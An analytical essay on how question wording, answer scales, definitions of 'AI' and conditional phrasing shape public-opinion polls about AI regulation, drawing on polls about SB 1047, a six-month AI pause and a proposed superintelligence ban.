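Just before asking about the bill, Bold Decision told respondents that California had long led the world in technology and that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California had only about 18 million jobs at the time. Bold Decision then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and four in five respondents said it was very or somewhat important.

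The next question included a warning that regulations like SB 1047 could take "investment and jobs away from California." Respondents had just read large figures for both and had mostly agreed that the industry mattered, so supporting the bill would have meant risking something they had just called important. The question's final sentence also began with "Given everything you just read," which prompted them to use the earlier information.

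According to Rosenblatt's summary, voters "express great concern" that such legislation would hamper innovation and hurt jobs. The pollster did not ask about this concern in any of the five questions in the published questionnaire. Respondents read this argument before answering a question about the bill, so the summary attributes the pollster's argument to the public.

Nobody randomly varied whether respondents saw the jobs question, so its effect is unknown. AIPI's July respondents also read the argument that the bill would push companies out of California, and 59% still supported it, so that argument alone is unlikely to have produced the Chamber's result. The jobs question, the references to startups and bureaucrats, or the lack of arguments for the bill probably contributed too.

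The two polls without arguments described the bill in nearly identical words and found 77% and 78% support, although different firms interviewed different populations four months apart. Such close agreement may be partly luck. AIPI's repeated surveys of Californians found 59% support in July, 65% in early August and 70% later that month, even though the last survey opened with the same description as the first. Differences of about 10 points can evidently arise without a drastic change of wording, but a difference of 34 points seems too large to arise that way.

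Results also varied among the same respondents within a single survey. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the legislation, 52% thought Newsom should sign it and 47% thought their representatives should vote for it. More respondents chose "not sure" when asked what a politician should do (34% and 38%) than when asked whether they supported the legislation (22%), and fewer were opposed.

The polls also seem to disagree about who should regulate AI. In Bold Decision's poll, 51% said the federal level was best for AI safety policy and 25% said the state level was. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. A voter who most wants a national law but prefers a state law to none would answer "federal" in the first poll and "California" in the second.

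A split-ballot experiment could measure the effect of each clause by starting from the joint text and independently randomizing whether the jobs question comes first, whether the bill applies to "large developers" or "small startups," and whether respondents read the case for the bill. This produces eight versions. Half of all respondents would get each feature, regardless of which others they get, so about 3,140 people in total would be enough to detect an average effect of 5 points for each feature. Testing whether the features reinforce one another would require a larger sample.

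### What joint drafting fixes

The blog Astral Codex Ten described the AIPI–Ball poll as an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by people who disagree. In such a study, each side can remove false descriptions before anyone sees a result and can put its case in its own words. Each side also has less reason to complain about the wording afterward.

That last advantage seems to have mattered for the follow-up questions. In AIPI's July poll, opponents were said to argue that the bill's supporters were "fear mongering," an argument few critics would lead with. Respondents agreed more with supporters' arguments than with opponents' by 57% to 16% in that poll, and by 70% to 16% in AIPI's *Poll* in early August. In the joint poll, the opponents' arguments were that the bill could concentrate power in the industry, that laws should focus on current harms, and that long-term risks were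 a national matter. Supporters' lead shrank to 54% against 28%. Critics apparently do better when a critic helps write their arguments, though the polls also took place at different times.

Another question in the joint poll named people and organizations on both sides. Supporters included most of the state legislature, Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large union. Critics included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco Mayor London Breed, academic groups, and many startups and investors. On this question, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics.

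Among Democrats, 68% supported the bill on the opening question, but only 50% sided with its supporters after seeing the names. Among Republicans, the figures were 53% and 47%. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats, so the larger fall among Democrats is what one would expect if some voters follow their party's leaders. This is weak evidence, however, because the later question also contained new arguments about burdens on startups, everyone answered it after the earlier questions, and it asked whose side respondents were on, not whether they supported the bill. A person can support a law while finding its critics more persuasive on some points. Only a split-ballot experiment could isolate the effect of the names.

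Joint drafting also leaves the choice of arguments to two parties. Ball's objections in the opening question were about open-source AI and concentrated power. The question left out the Chamber's warning that companies would leave and take their jobs with them. Voters may care more about jobs than about open-source software, so the 62% does not show how the bill would have fared against its most effective opponents. The description was also slightly more flattering because it gave the bill's full name, which begins with "Safe and Secure Innovation."

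In all three polls with arguments, the opponents described in the question objected that the bill would do harm or that someone else should regulate, and none said it was too weak. A voter who wanted a much stricter law would have found the listed supporters closer to her own view, and may have said yes for that reason. If so, the arguments encouraged people to compare the bill with no bill, and the 62% combines people who were satisfied with the bill and people who thought it was good but insufficient. AIPI did ask separately in August whether the bill should be less strict. A drafter who wants to know how both people who find the bill too strict and people who find it too weak react could add a third argument to the question, such as "Other critics say the bill does too little to be worth passing."

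### The six-month pause

Polls on a pause in AI development test the effect of arguments better, because one pollster varied the arguments at random. In the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on certain large-scale AI systems. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults about the letter and its signers' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity." Asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 69% said they would.

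Readers objected that the question mentioned only one side. Within days, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens and randomly gave each one of three versions: the policy alone, the original wording, or the original wording plus a sentence saying that critics said the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened research that offers "enormous social and economic benefits." Later that month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,444 adults a similar question, but changed "more than 1,000" leaders to "some" and attributed the opposing view to other technology leaders.

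| Poll (April 2023) | Respondents | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | 20,810 | Letter | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | About 333 | Policy only | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | About 333 | Letter | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | About 333 | Letter and critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2,444 | Letter from "some" leaders, other leaders' view | 51% | 25% |

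(Rethink Priorities gives YouGov's lowest figure as 58%, probably because of rounding.)

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but the experiment was too small to establish that. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is at least 7 points. Mentioning the letter raised support by 4 points in this sample, which is compatible with a true effect from −3 to +11 points. Adding the critics lowered it by 1 point, which is compatible with a true fall of 8 points.

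The identical question drew 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second. That 8-point drop is larger than chance would explain and larger than any difference between the three versions. News coverage may have faded, and the second poll excluded noncitizens. The preceding questions also differed. In the first poll, respondents had answered only one question, about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the second, they had already rated nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI. That list might have increased support for a pause, or it might have reduced support by making AI look minor next to nuclear war, which worried far more people.

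Another result from the same two polls suggests that earlier questions don't always affect answers. The first poll asked the pause question, which mentioned profound risks, and then immediately asked how concerned people were that AI would end humanity. The second poll asked about this concern before the pause question and added an option for people who thought such an outcome was impossible. In both polls, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Several things changed between the polls, however, so opposite effects may have canceled out.

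Rethink Priorities attributed its lower figure of 51% to its more neutral wording. This can only be part of the explanation, since YouGov's version with critics was also fairly balanced and got 60%. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, but this seems to explain little of the gap. In its survey, 20% chose that answer and 4% said they did not know, a total only about 4 points higher than the roughly 20% who took neither side in YouGov's version. A neutral option should also draw people away from opposition, but opposition was 5 points higher. Support may have been lower because Rethink Priorities gave the critics the same status as the signers, or because its sample came from the online platform Prolific.

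Support ranged over 18 points. A gap of 8 points appeared even with the wording unchanged, and the only randomized comparison found differences of 1 to 4 points. Wording may well explain several points of the 18-point range, but differences in timing, samples and earlier questions probably explain at least as much.

The results of the SB 1047 polls differed much more than those of the three versions of YouGov's question because the Chamber and AIPI used different descriptions of the policy as well as different arguments. Most of their respondents had no other source of information about the bill. YouGov changed only the arguments. Its three versions all ended with the same short, understandable policy, and many respondents may already have heard about the letter. A respondent who reads that a law fines small startups on the orders of bureaucrats is judging a different law from one who reads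 that it makes large companies test for catastrophic risks. If a pollster has time to check only one part of a question, it is more important to check the description than the balance of the arguments.

### What people take "AI" to mean

Respondents also interpret the word "AI" differently, however well a survey describes the policy. In February, Pew Research Center asked Americans an open-ended question about "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind." In *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. Someone thinking of a homework helper may see little reason to pause AI development, while someone thinking of a science-fiction robot may support a ban.

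In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven looked for the effect of these differences. It asked 500 American adults whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Overall, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. Among people who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

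Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about determined their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who dislike AI may mention its effects on society when an interviewer asks them to justify their answer. An experiment would settle this by randomly asking some respondents about AI's effects on them personally and others about its effects on society.

The available experiments give only limited reassurance that the choice of term doesn't affect answers. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported in GovAI's *Appendix C*, respondents were about equally likely to agree that a technology needs careful management whether the question said "AI," "robots" or both. But 82% agreed with the statement about AI and robots and only 6% disagreed, so the term had little room to affect the result. The same respondents were clearly less supportive of developing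 "high-level machine intelligence" than of developing AI, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Naming a more powerful kind of AI changed their answers, as expected if they were reading the question.

Pollsters can define AI for respondents, but the definition can also influence the results. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a pilot survey in which 250 people first defined AI themselves. Some described a computation, and others a sentient, autonomous being. Each then read one of five short definitions, all about finding patterns in large amounts of data, and 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. Such a definition would produce misleading answers in a poll about banning superintelligence, because it describes a data-analysis tool and the ban concerns something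 much more powerful.

In January 2023, Monmouth University used a more dramatic definition of AI, "computers that can think for themselves." Only 9% of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities survey three months later. Rethink Priorities suspected that the phrase had made people imagine something hostile. That would explain the pessimism, but it cannot explain all the differences between the surveys, because frightened respondents should also want more regulation. Only 55% of Monmouth's respondents favored a federal agency for AI similar to the one that approves drugs, compared with 70% of Rethink Priorities'.

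The AIMS survey displayed definitions of key terms at the top of each page but left other terms undefined. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* explains that some terms were left undefined because the way people understand them is part of the public opinion the survey is meant to track. This makes sense for a long-running study of attitudes. But a poll on a specific law should state which systems the law covers, because respondents who have the wrong systems in mind are not giving an opinion on that law.

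### Asking people to explain their answers

In *cognitive interviewing*, a researcher asks a few people to answer draft questions, then explores how they understood each one and arrived at an answer. CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing* notes that US statistical agencies use the method often. It can expose errors that the percentages don't show, because answers from people who misunderstood a question are counted like any others.

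Greenberg and Harris give several examples from psychology. In one study, many participants said they would finish a restaurant meal they did not enjoy, which looked like an irrational attachment to money already spent. When the researchers asked why, many said they had imagined eating with other people and did not want to seem rude. In another study, people seemed delusional because they agreed that insects crawled on them or that television carried messages meant just for them. Some of them had lice, and others were referring to targeted advertising.

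Gallup used this method before asking about AI in more than 140 countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes 48 interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Participants generally took AI to mean chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general. Defining AI as something that lets computers do what "usually require[s] human thinking" confused more people than it helped, so Gallup replaced the definition with common uses and the names of familiar tools.

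After the interviews, Gallup also decided against asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, because many participants were both. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried." Gallup now asks about each feeling separately. Participants who had never used AI often gave thoughtful reasons for their opinions, which is some evidence against the fear that polls on AI only collect answers made up on the spot. Rethink Priorities had the same fear about its own questions and was running a qualitative project to learn how people think about them.

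In a poll on AI regulation, the most useful people to interview are those who say "oppose." Asking them why can separate those who think a bill restricts too much from those who think it does too little, without suggesting either answer. A few interviews are enough to discover that a reason exists. If one opponent in ten objects that a testing law is too weak, 30 interviews with randomly chosen opponents have a 96% chance of including at least one such person. Estimating how common the objection is requires a much larger sample, so a pollster can add an open-ended "Why?" to the main survey and sort the replies.

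## Choosing the verb and the answer scale

After describing a policy, a pollster still has to choose a verb, such as "ban," "pause" or "require," and decide how people can answer. She can ask a question or offer a statement to agree with, present one policy or a list, and include or omit answers such as "neither" and "not sure." In experiments, several of these choices have shifted results by more than 20 points.

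### "Forbid" and "not allow"

In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. Forbidding the speeches and not allowing them are the same policy, but 54% of the first group wanted to forbid them and 75% of the second group did not want to allow them, according to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which summarizes a book of wording experiments by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* explains that Donald Rugg, who published the result in 1941, thought "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

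Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1974 and twice in 1976. Americans had become much more tolerant, but the gap remained. Nearly 80% were against forbidding the speeches, yet only about 55% would allow them. Questions about cigarette advertising on television produced a similar gap. But replacing "abortion" with "ending a pregnancy" did not change the answers, so not every change of wording matters.

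Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, proposed that indifferent people cause the gap. Someone without strong feelings does not want to forbid a thing but does not endorse allowing it either, so she says no to both questions. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation. If it is right, subtraction gives the size of the indifferent group:

| | 1940 | 1970s |
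|---|---|---|
| Would forbid the speeches | 54% | About 20% |
| Would allow them | 25% | About 55% |
| Would say no to both questions | 21% | About 25% |

The subtraction assumes that everyone answered and that nobody would say yes to both.

In her meta-analysis of forbid/allow experiments, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999), Bregje Holleman notes that researchers usually attribute the asymmetry to the verbs' extreme connotations, which lead people with moderate views to avoid a "yes" that sounds too strong. On this explanation, the verb affects which answer these people choose but not their attitudes. In Holleman's later experiments, "forbid" and "not allow" usually produced different results, but not always.

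### Verbs for AI policies

These experiments suggest that fewer people will say yes to "Should the government ban superintelligence?" than will say no to "Should the government allow companies to build superintelligence?" Suppose 45% of people want a ban, 30% want to let companies go ahead, and 25% are indifferent and answer no to both questions. Then 45% would say yes to a ban, but 70% would say no to allowing the technology. Opposing campaigns could each cite one of these figures and be reporting their poll accurately.

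"Pause" and "slow" sound milder than "ban," so they should draw more support from people with moderate views. But they usually also describe milder policies, so simply comparing support for a ban with support for a pause cannot show whether the wording or the policy explains the difference. A fair test would keep the policy the same and ask half the respondents about "banning" new training runs for six months and the other half about "pausing" them for six months. "Slow" is also vague, since one supporter may have a month's delay in mind and another twenty years.

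"Require" should be the easiest of the four verbs to agree with, because it lets companies continue once they comply. Requiring safety tests before release is the same rule as banning the release of untested systems, but the "require" wording will probably get more support. The size of the difference is hard to guess from experiments on speeches and cigarettes.

A pollster who swaps one term for another can also change the policy by accident. In March 2026, *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (Morris, 2026) reported that 76% of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants and 45% supported "amnesty." Each of the 1,035 adults polled answered one or both versions, with unrelated questions in between. Morris attributes the 31-point gap entirely to wording, but part of it may reflect real opinions about two different policies. The "path" was open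 only to people who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check, while the "amnesty" had no such conditions, so someone can consistently support the first and oppose the second.

The word "moratorium" can name opposite policies. Holden Karnofsky used it in 2023 for a halt to large training runs. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues use it for a provision in President Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill that would have halted state regulation of AI for ten years. People who want strict rules would probably support the first moratorium and oppose the second.

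"Ban" has the same problem. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of voters opposed that provision on state laws. A reader who saw only the title might think voters opposed banning AI. A survey question should therefore name what would stop, as in "a halt to training more powerful AI systems" or "a halt to state laws on AI."

### Pairing "require" with "allow"

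Choosing two verbs can help with the problem that a "no" to a middling policy may come from either side. Suppose a pollster asks whether the government should *require* safety tests before a company releases an AI system, and later whether it should *allow* companies to release systems that pass. If people compare the requirement with the status quo, the four positions give four different pairs of answers:

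| Position on mandatory testing | Require tests? | Allow release after a pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | No | Yes |
| About right | Yes | Yes |
| Insufficient but good | Yes | No |
| Counterproductive | No | No |

Indifferent people also tend to say no to both questions, so their answers would look the same as those of people who want a ban and think testing is counterproductive. There could be many more indifferent people, but offering a "no opinion" answer should help. People who say no to the requirement because it is not strict enough would also end up in the last row. The pair of questions is therefore better at finding people who consider testing good but insufficient than at counting those who consider it counterproductive.

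### Statements to agree or disagree with

Many AI polls, including one by the AI Policy Institute in June 2026, ask respondents whether they agree with statements. *Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. People may agree out of politeness, to save effort, or because they think of reasons for a claim more easily than reasons against it.

To detect acquiescence, a researcher randomly gives half the respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. If a share $a$ of people agree with anything and a share $p$ of the others really hold the view, then agreement with the two versions is

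$$A_1 = a + (1-a)p \quad \text{and} \quad A_2 = a + (1-a)(1-p).$$

If one group is asked about a statement and another group about its opposite, the shares who agree add up to $1 + a$, where $a$ is the share of people who agree with anything. Suppose 70% of one group agree that the government should pause AI development, and 45% of the other group agree that it should not. Then $a$ is 15%, and support among people who responded to the content is $(70-15)/85$, or about 65%. If some people also disagree with everything, the 15% is the share who agree with everything minus the share who disagree with everything.

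Hill and Roberts (2023) published experiments of this kind on conspiracy theories and political misperceptions. Acquiescence raised the estimated number of believers by up to half for some claims and by more for others. Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected an error in the education data for 14 respondents, which should matter mainly for comparisons between groups.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, inflates support for unpopular views more than for popular ones. If one respondent in ten agrees with every statement, a belief that 10% of the others hold appears to have 19% support, while a policy that 70% of the others support appears to have 73%. Acquiescence can therefore badly distort estimates of how many people want no rules on AI while barely affecting the majority for safety testing.

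In "The Acquiescence Quagmire," Schuman and Presser found the effects of acquiescence much less clear-cut than they had expected. One difficulty is that two statements can look like opposites when they aren't. Researchers in a 1960 study used one statement that it was hardly fair to bring children into the world and another that children had a wonderful future. They took contradictory answers as evidence of acquiescence, but a person who expects a mediocre future can reasonably reject both statements.

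The AIMS survey has a similar pair of statements. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that in 2023, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, so at least 5% must have agreed with both. Some may have been acquiescing, and others may have feared that people would use well-controlled AI to kill everyone.

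People who think a policy is good but insufficient will agree both that Congress should pass a bill and that the bill is too weak. A researcher who treats the second statement as the reverse of the first will mistake this coherent view for acquiescence, and may delete those respondents as careless.

Statements can also include reasons, which make them harder to reject. In the Common Sense Media poll of 1,022 voters, 81% agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." Far fewer, 59%, opposed the ten-year provision. Among Republicans, 78% agreed with the statement, but 31% supported the provision. At least 9% of Republicans therefore agreed with the statement and also supported the provision, which would sideline the states. The poll cannot show whether this was due to acquiescence, the appealing first half of the statement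 or confusion about the provision.

Asking "Do you support or oppose this provision?" avoids giving respondents an assertion to go along with. A pollster who needs to keep an agree/disagree item for comparison with older surveys can reverse its wording for a random half of the sample and publish the results for both versions.

### Lists of policies

Pollsters often save time by putting several policies in a grid, with the question at the top, one policy per row and the answers in columns. Some respondents skip the question and read only the rows.

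In early 2025, YouGov tested different ways of presenting the word "ban" by asking 2,452 people about five proposed bans. One group saw "Do you support or oppose a ban on each of the following" above a plain list. A second group saw the same question and list, with "ban" in bold and underlined. For a third group, YouGov moved the word from the question into each item on the list, as in "a ban on TikTok."

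| Support for a ban | "Ban" at the top | "Ban" in bold at the top | "Ban" in each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, Republicans | 39% | 44% | 78% |
| Transgender athletes in college sports, Republicans | 33% | 42% | 91% |
| Transgender athletes in college sports, independents | 32% | 47% | 69% |
| TikTok, Republicans | 48% | 47% | 56% |
| Dynamic ticket pricing, Democrats | 39% | 34% | 53% |

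In the plain grid, which did not repeat the word "ban" in each row, 60% of Democrats appeared to want a ban on DEI programs. When each row included the word, 86% opposed a ban. Most of that 60% had evidently answered whether they liked the programs rather than whether they wanted a ban. Bold type had no significant effect on any of the five items.

A rough calculation can estimate how many people missed the word "ban." When the question was clear, 14% of Democrats supported the DEI ban. If a share $m$ of Democrats in the first group overlooked "ban" and answered about the programs themselves, support should be $0.14(1-m) + 0.86m$. Setting this equal to the observed 60% gives $m \approx 64\%$. The same calculation for Republicans gives 70%. It assumes that everyone who opposes a ban likes what it would prohibit. This is plausible for DEI programs but not for ticket pricing, since people can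 dislike high prices without wanting to outlaw them.

A grid on AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose 70% of people want a ban on superintelligence, but two-thirds of respondents read only the word "superintelligence" and say whether they support the technology. The poll would report 43% support for the ban because it would count opponents of the technology as opponents of the ban, and nobody could tell from the percentages. The YouGov topics were familiar and divisive, so respondents may have answered them faster than they would answer questions about licensing. But a pollster can avoid the risk simply by writing out the policy in every row.

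The same problem may have slightly affected a survey of 2,000 adults that the firm Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute in the fall of 2025. Respondents rated possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI from "very good" to "very bad." In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason, and 23% called it a bad one. Some of the 23% may have thought the danger too remote to count. Others probably meant that extinction itself would be bad, not that it was a bad reason. Only 48% of those who scored worst on a quiz about what AI can do called extinction a good reason, compared with 79% of those who scored best. Careful readers doing better on both the quiz and the survey question could explain this gap, though better-informed people may also just worry more.

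### When the same people support several policies

Survey respondents also rated a list of approaches to advanced AI, each separately, on a five-point scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose," with "neither" in the middle and a separate "not sure" option. They had read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and rated the benefits and risks of both, so many had probably thought about the subject more than the average adult.

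The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed it. Pharmaceutical-style regulation, with extensive testing before deployment, had about as much support, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Software-style regulation ranked third, ahead of the pause, so its support was between 64% and about 73%. Unrestricted development was the least popular option in most groups. Its support was highest among people with low quiz scores, at 39%, so overall support was at most about 39%.

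If shares $A$ and $B$ of respondents support two policies, at least $A + B - 100\%$ must support both:

| Pair | Least possible overlap | Can one person consistently support both? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy regulation, pharmaceutical-style rules | About 46% | Yes, one is an example of the other |
| Heavy regulation, pause | 37% | Yes, as successive stages or as two improvements on the status quo |
| Pharmaceutical-style rules, software-style rules | About 37% | Only as improvements on the status quo, or for different kinds of AI |
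| Software-style rules, pause | 28% | Same as above |
| Unrestricted development, pause | 0% | Hardly |

Between 37% and 64% of respondents may have supported both heavy regulation and a pause. At least 10% supported those two and pharmaceutical-style rules. The actual overlaps could be much larger than these minimums.

Most of these pairs conflict only on the match reading of "support." On the comparison reading, a person who prefers a pause can also support heavy or even light regulation. The large overlap between supporters of software-style rules and supporters of a pause suggests that many people read the list this way. But some respondents may not have known that software companies can usually release a product without a safety review, and others may have ticked "support" for every item.

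Support for unrestricted development is a useful test of careless answering, because it contradicts support for heavy regulation under any interpretation. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but three other approaches were more popular, and heavy regulation was the most popular. Since both options had at least 52% support, at least 4% of the AI workers surveyed supported both. The true figure may be much higher, and anyone with the individual answers could count these respondents to estimate careless answering.

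The 5% support for "fast, unregulated development" in the institute's summary comes from a separate question, in which respondents chose one answer about when companies should develop advanced AI. In the list, 39% of people with low quiz scores supported unrestricted development. Low scorers made up 15% of the sample, so those supporters alone were almost 6% of all respondents. Respondents evidently support more things when they can rate each one than when they have to choose.

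The list partly distinguishes people who think regulation is too weak from people who think it is bad. Someone who wants a pause can also support heavy regulation if they consider it good but insufficient, or oppose it if they consider it counterproductive. Only 12% opposed heavy regulation, so at most 12% can have expressed the view that a pause is good and regulation is counterproductive, and that figure also includes people who want no rules. The totals do not show how many supporters of both policies would be satisfied with regulation alone.

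### Opinions that people don't have

In a series of experiments, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist, and about a third offered an opinion. Schuman and Presser disliked tricking respondents, so they asked about a real bill that they expected few people to know. They concluded that around 30% of the public will judge a proposed law they know nothing about if the question has no explicit "don't know" option. Respondents guessed what the bill would do, often wrongly, and based their opinions on that guess, so their answers were not random.

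An appealing name can therefore create support. Suppose 20% of people know what a responsible scaling policy is and are evenly divided about it. Of the other 80%, three in ten guess from the name, and three-quarters of those guesses are favorable. The poll would show 28% in favor and 16% opposed. Leaving out the undecided would raise reported support to 64%, although more than half of the opinions counted would be guesses.

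Far fewer people guess when a question offers a "don't know" option. When Schuman and Presser asked whether local courts were too harsh with criminals or not harsh enough, 6.8% said they did not know. When the question also offered the option of not having enough information to say, 29.0% chose it. But some people choose "don't know" because they don't want to reveal an opinion or make the effort to recall one, so the option can also hide real views.

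If an online poll doesn't offer "not sure," a respondent who doesn't know the answer can only skip the question or guess, because there is no interviewer to tell. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) explains that its "no answer" category combines online skips, telephone refusals and, when the question didn't offer "not sure," telephone respondents who said they didn't know. A "no answer" share of 1% or 2% doesn't mean that nearly everyone has an opinion, since some online respondents may have guessed.

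"Neither support nor oppose" and "not sure" mean different things, but the same people may choose whichever one the pollster offers. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether people supported new data centers in their area. The scale had a neutral midpoint, and 30% chose "neither," while almost nobody was recorded as unsure. On another AI question in the same survey, respondents could choose the federal government, state governments or "not sure," and 33% chose "not sure." The topics differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

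A neutral option can also attract respondents who think a policy is better than nothing but too weak. They may read "support" as approval of a weak law and "oppose" as a vote for no law, so they settle for "neither." In the results, they look the same as people who have never thought about AI. Offering both "neither" and "not sure" separates them from people who don't know, but not from people who are indifferent.

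### Two polls on the pace of AI

Polls from 2026 seem to show what happens when a "not sure" answer is missing. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in February, and AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults in September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The AP-NORC percentages below come from Ortutay and Sanders.

| AI is developing... | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
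| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| At about the right pace | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Not reported |

AP-NORC's polls normally seem to have very few missing opinions. When AP-NORC (2026) asked 1,165 adults in July whether the country was heading in the right direction, it recorded almost no "don't know" answers, and 2% skipped the question or refused.

The headline figures from the Pew and AP-NORC polls are nearly identical, but the results differ among respondents who gave an opinion. Of these, 75% in the Pew poll said that AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll.

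Guessing could explain much of the difference. If Pew had not offered "not sure" and the 16% who chose it had split evenly among the other answers, the results would have been about 68%, 24% and 7%, fairly close to AP-NORC's. A third poll, conducted by YouGov in late May and early June, also fits this explanation. It found 65% saying too quickly, 22% about right and only 1% too slowly, leaving about 12%. In both polls where many people gave no opinion, almost nobody wanted AI to move faster.

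The results by party do not fit this explanation as well. In the YouGov poll, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 54% and 76% in the AP-NORC poll. Removing a "not sure" option should raise the shares for the remaining answers or leave them unchanged, so it cannot explain the 12-point drop among Republicans. Their opinions may have changed. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump has pushed back against slowing AI down because of competition with China. The pollsters also recruited different people, may have classified independents differently, and worded their questions differently, with AP-NORC asking about AI development in the United States.

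The comparison therefore cannot show how many of the 8% who wanted faster development were guessing. To find out, a pollster would have to offer "not sure" to a random half of the same sample.

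## Conditional questions

A *conditional question* asks about support for a policy that would start or end when a condition is met. Many AI polls ask about restrictions of this kind. For example, "No superintelligence until it is proven safe" could describe more than one proposal, because its meaning depends on five things and the phrase leaves out two of them.

| Part | In the phrase | What respondents may assume |
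|---|---|---|
| Policy | "No superintelligence" | A halt to research, to training or only to release |
| Condition | "Safe" | Safe from extinction, from misuse or from mass unemployment |
| Standard of proof | "Proven" | A mathematical proof, years of testing or a favorable report |
| Judge | Missing | The developer, a government agency, scientists or voters |
| Belief about the condition | Missing | Proof will come next year, in decades or never |

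Suppose two respondents say yes to prohibiting superintelligence until researchers prove it safe, and both would allow it after that. One thinks researchers have a 50% chance each year of finding the proof, and the other thinks they have a 2% chance. If the chance $p$ stays the same every year, the average wait is $1/p$ years, so the first respondent expects a short delay of 2 years and the second expects a halt of 50 years, which is close to a permanent ban.

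A person who is sure that proof is impossible can also say yes, and so can a person who would oppose even a safe superintelligence but prefers a temporary prohibition to none. At the other extreme, someone who would accept a company's own safety report as proof may say yes to what she sees as a formality.

Here too, people on either side can answer "no", since someone who wants a permanent prohibition may object to the word "until" because it implies that superintelligence would eventually be acceptable.

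### "Never" and "not yet"

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked American adults to choose one answer about when companies should develop superhuman AI. The institute's headline figure of 64% combines two answers: that companies should never build superhuman AI, and that they should wait for proof that it is safe and that people can control it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the two answers separately, with 30% saying never and 34% saying only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe.

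Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, labeled the two groups together "not bought in." It labeled people "bought in" if they wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The same question about expert-level AI, which would match skilled human experts, shows what the sum conceals:

| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
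| Only after it is shown safe | 40% | 34% |
| Sum ("not bought in") | 57% | 64% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| "Bought in" | 17% | 16% |

The sum is only 7 points higher for superhuman AI because "never" is 13 points higher and the conditional answer is 6 points lower. A reader who sees only the sums would conclude that Americans are slightly more cautious about the stronger technology and would miss that far more of them reject it outright.

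The sum also combines people who would disagree with each other once superhuman AI was shown to be safe. Fewer than half of the 64% chose an answer that rules it out forever, so a campaigner for a permanent ban, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, could not fairly cite 64% as the share who want one. Some of the 34% who didn't rule it out forever might still vote for a permanent ban because they prefer it to the status quo, but the survey didn't include that comparison.

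Even the separate figures don't fully distinguish the two views. Someone who believes nobody can ever show that superhuman AI is safe could reasonably choose either answer, since both lead to the same outcome.

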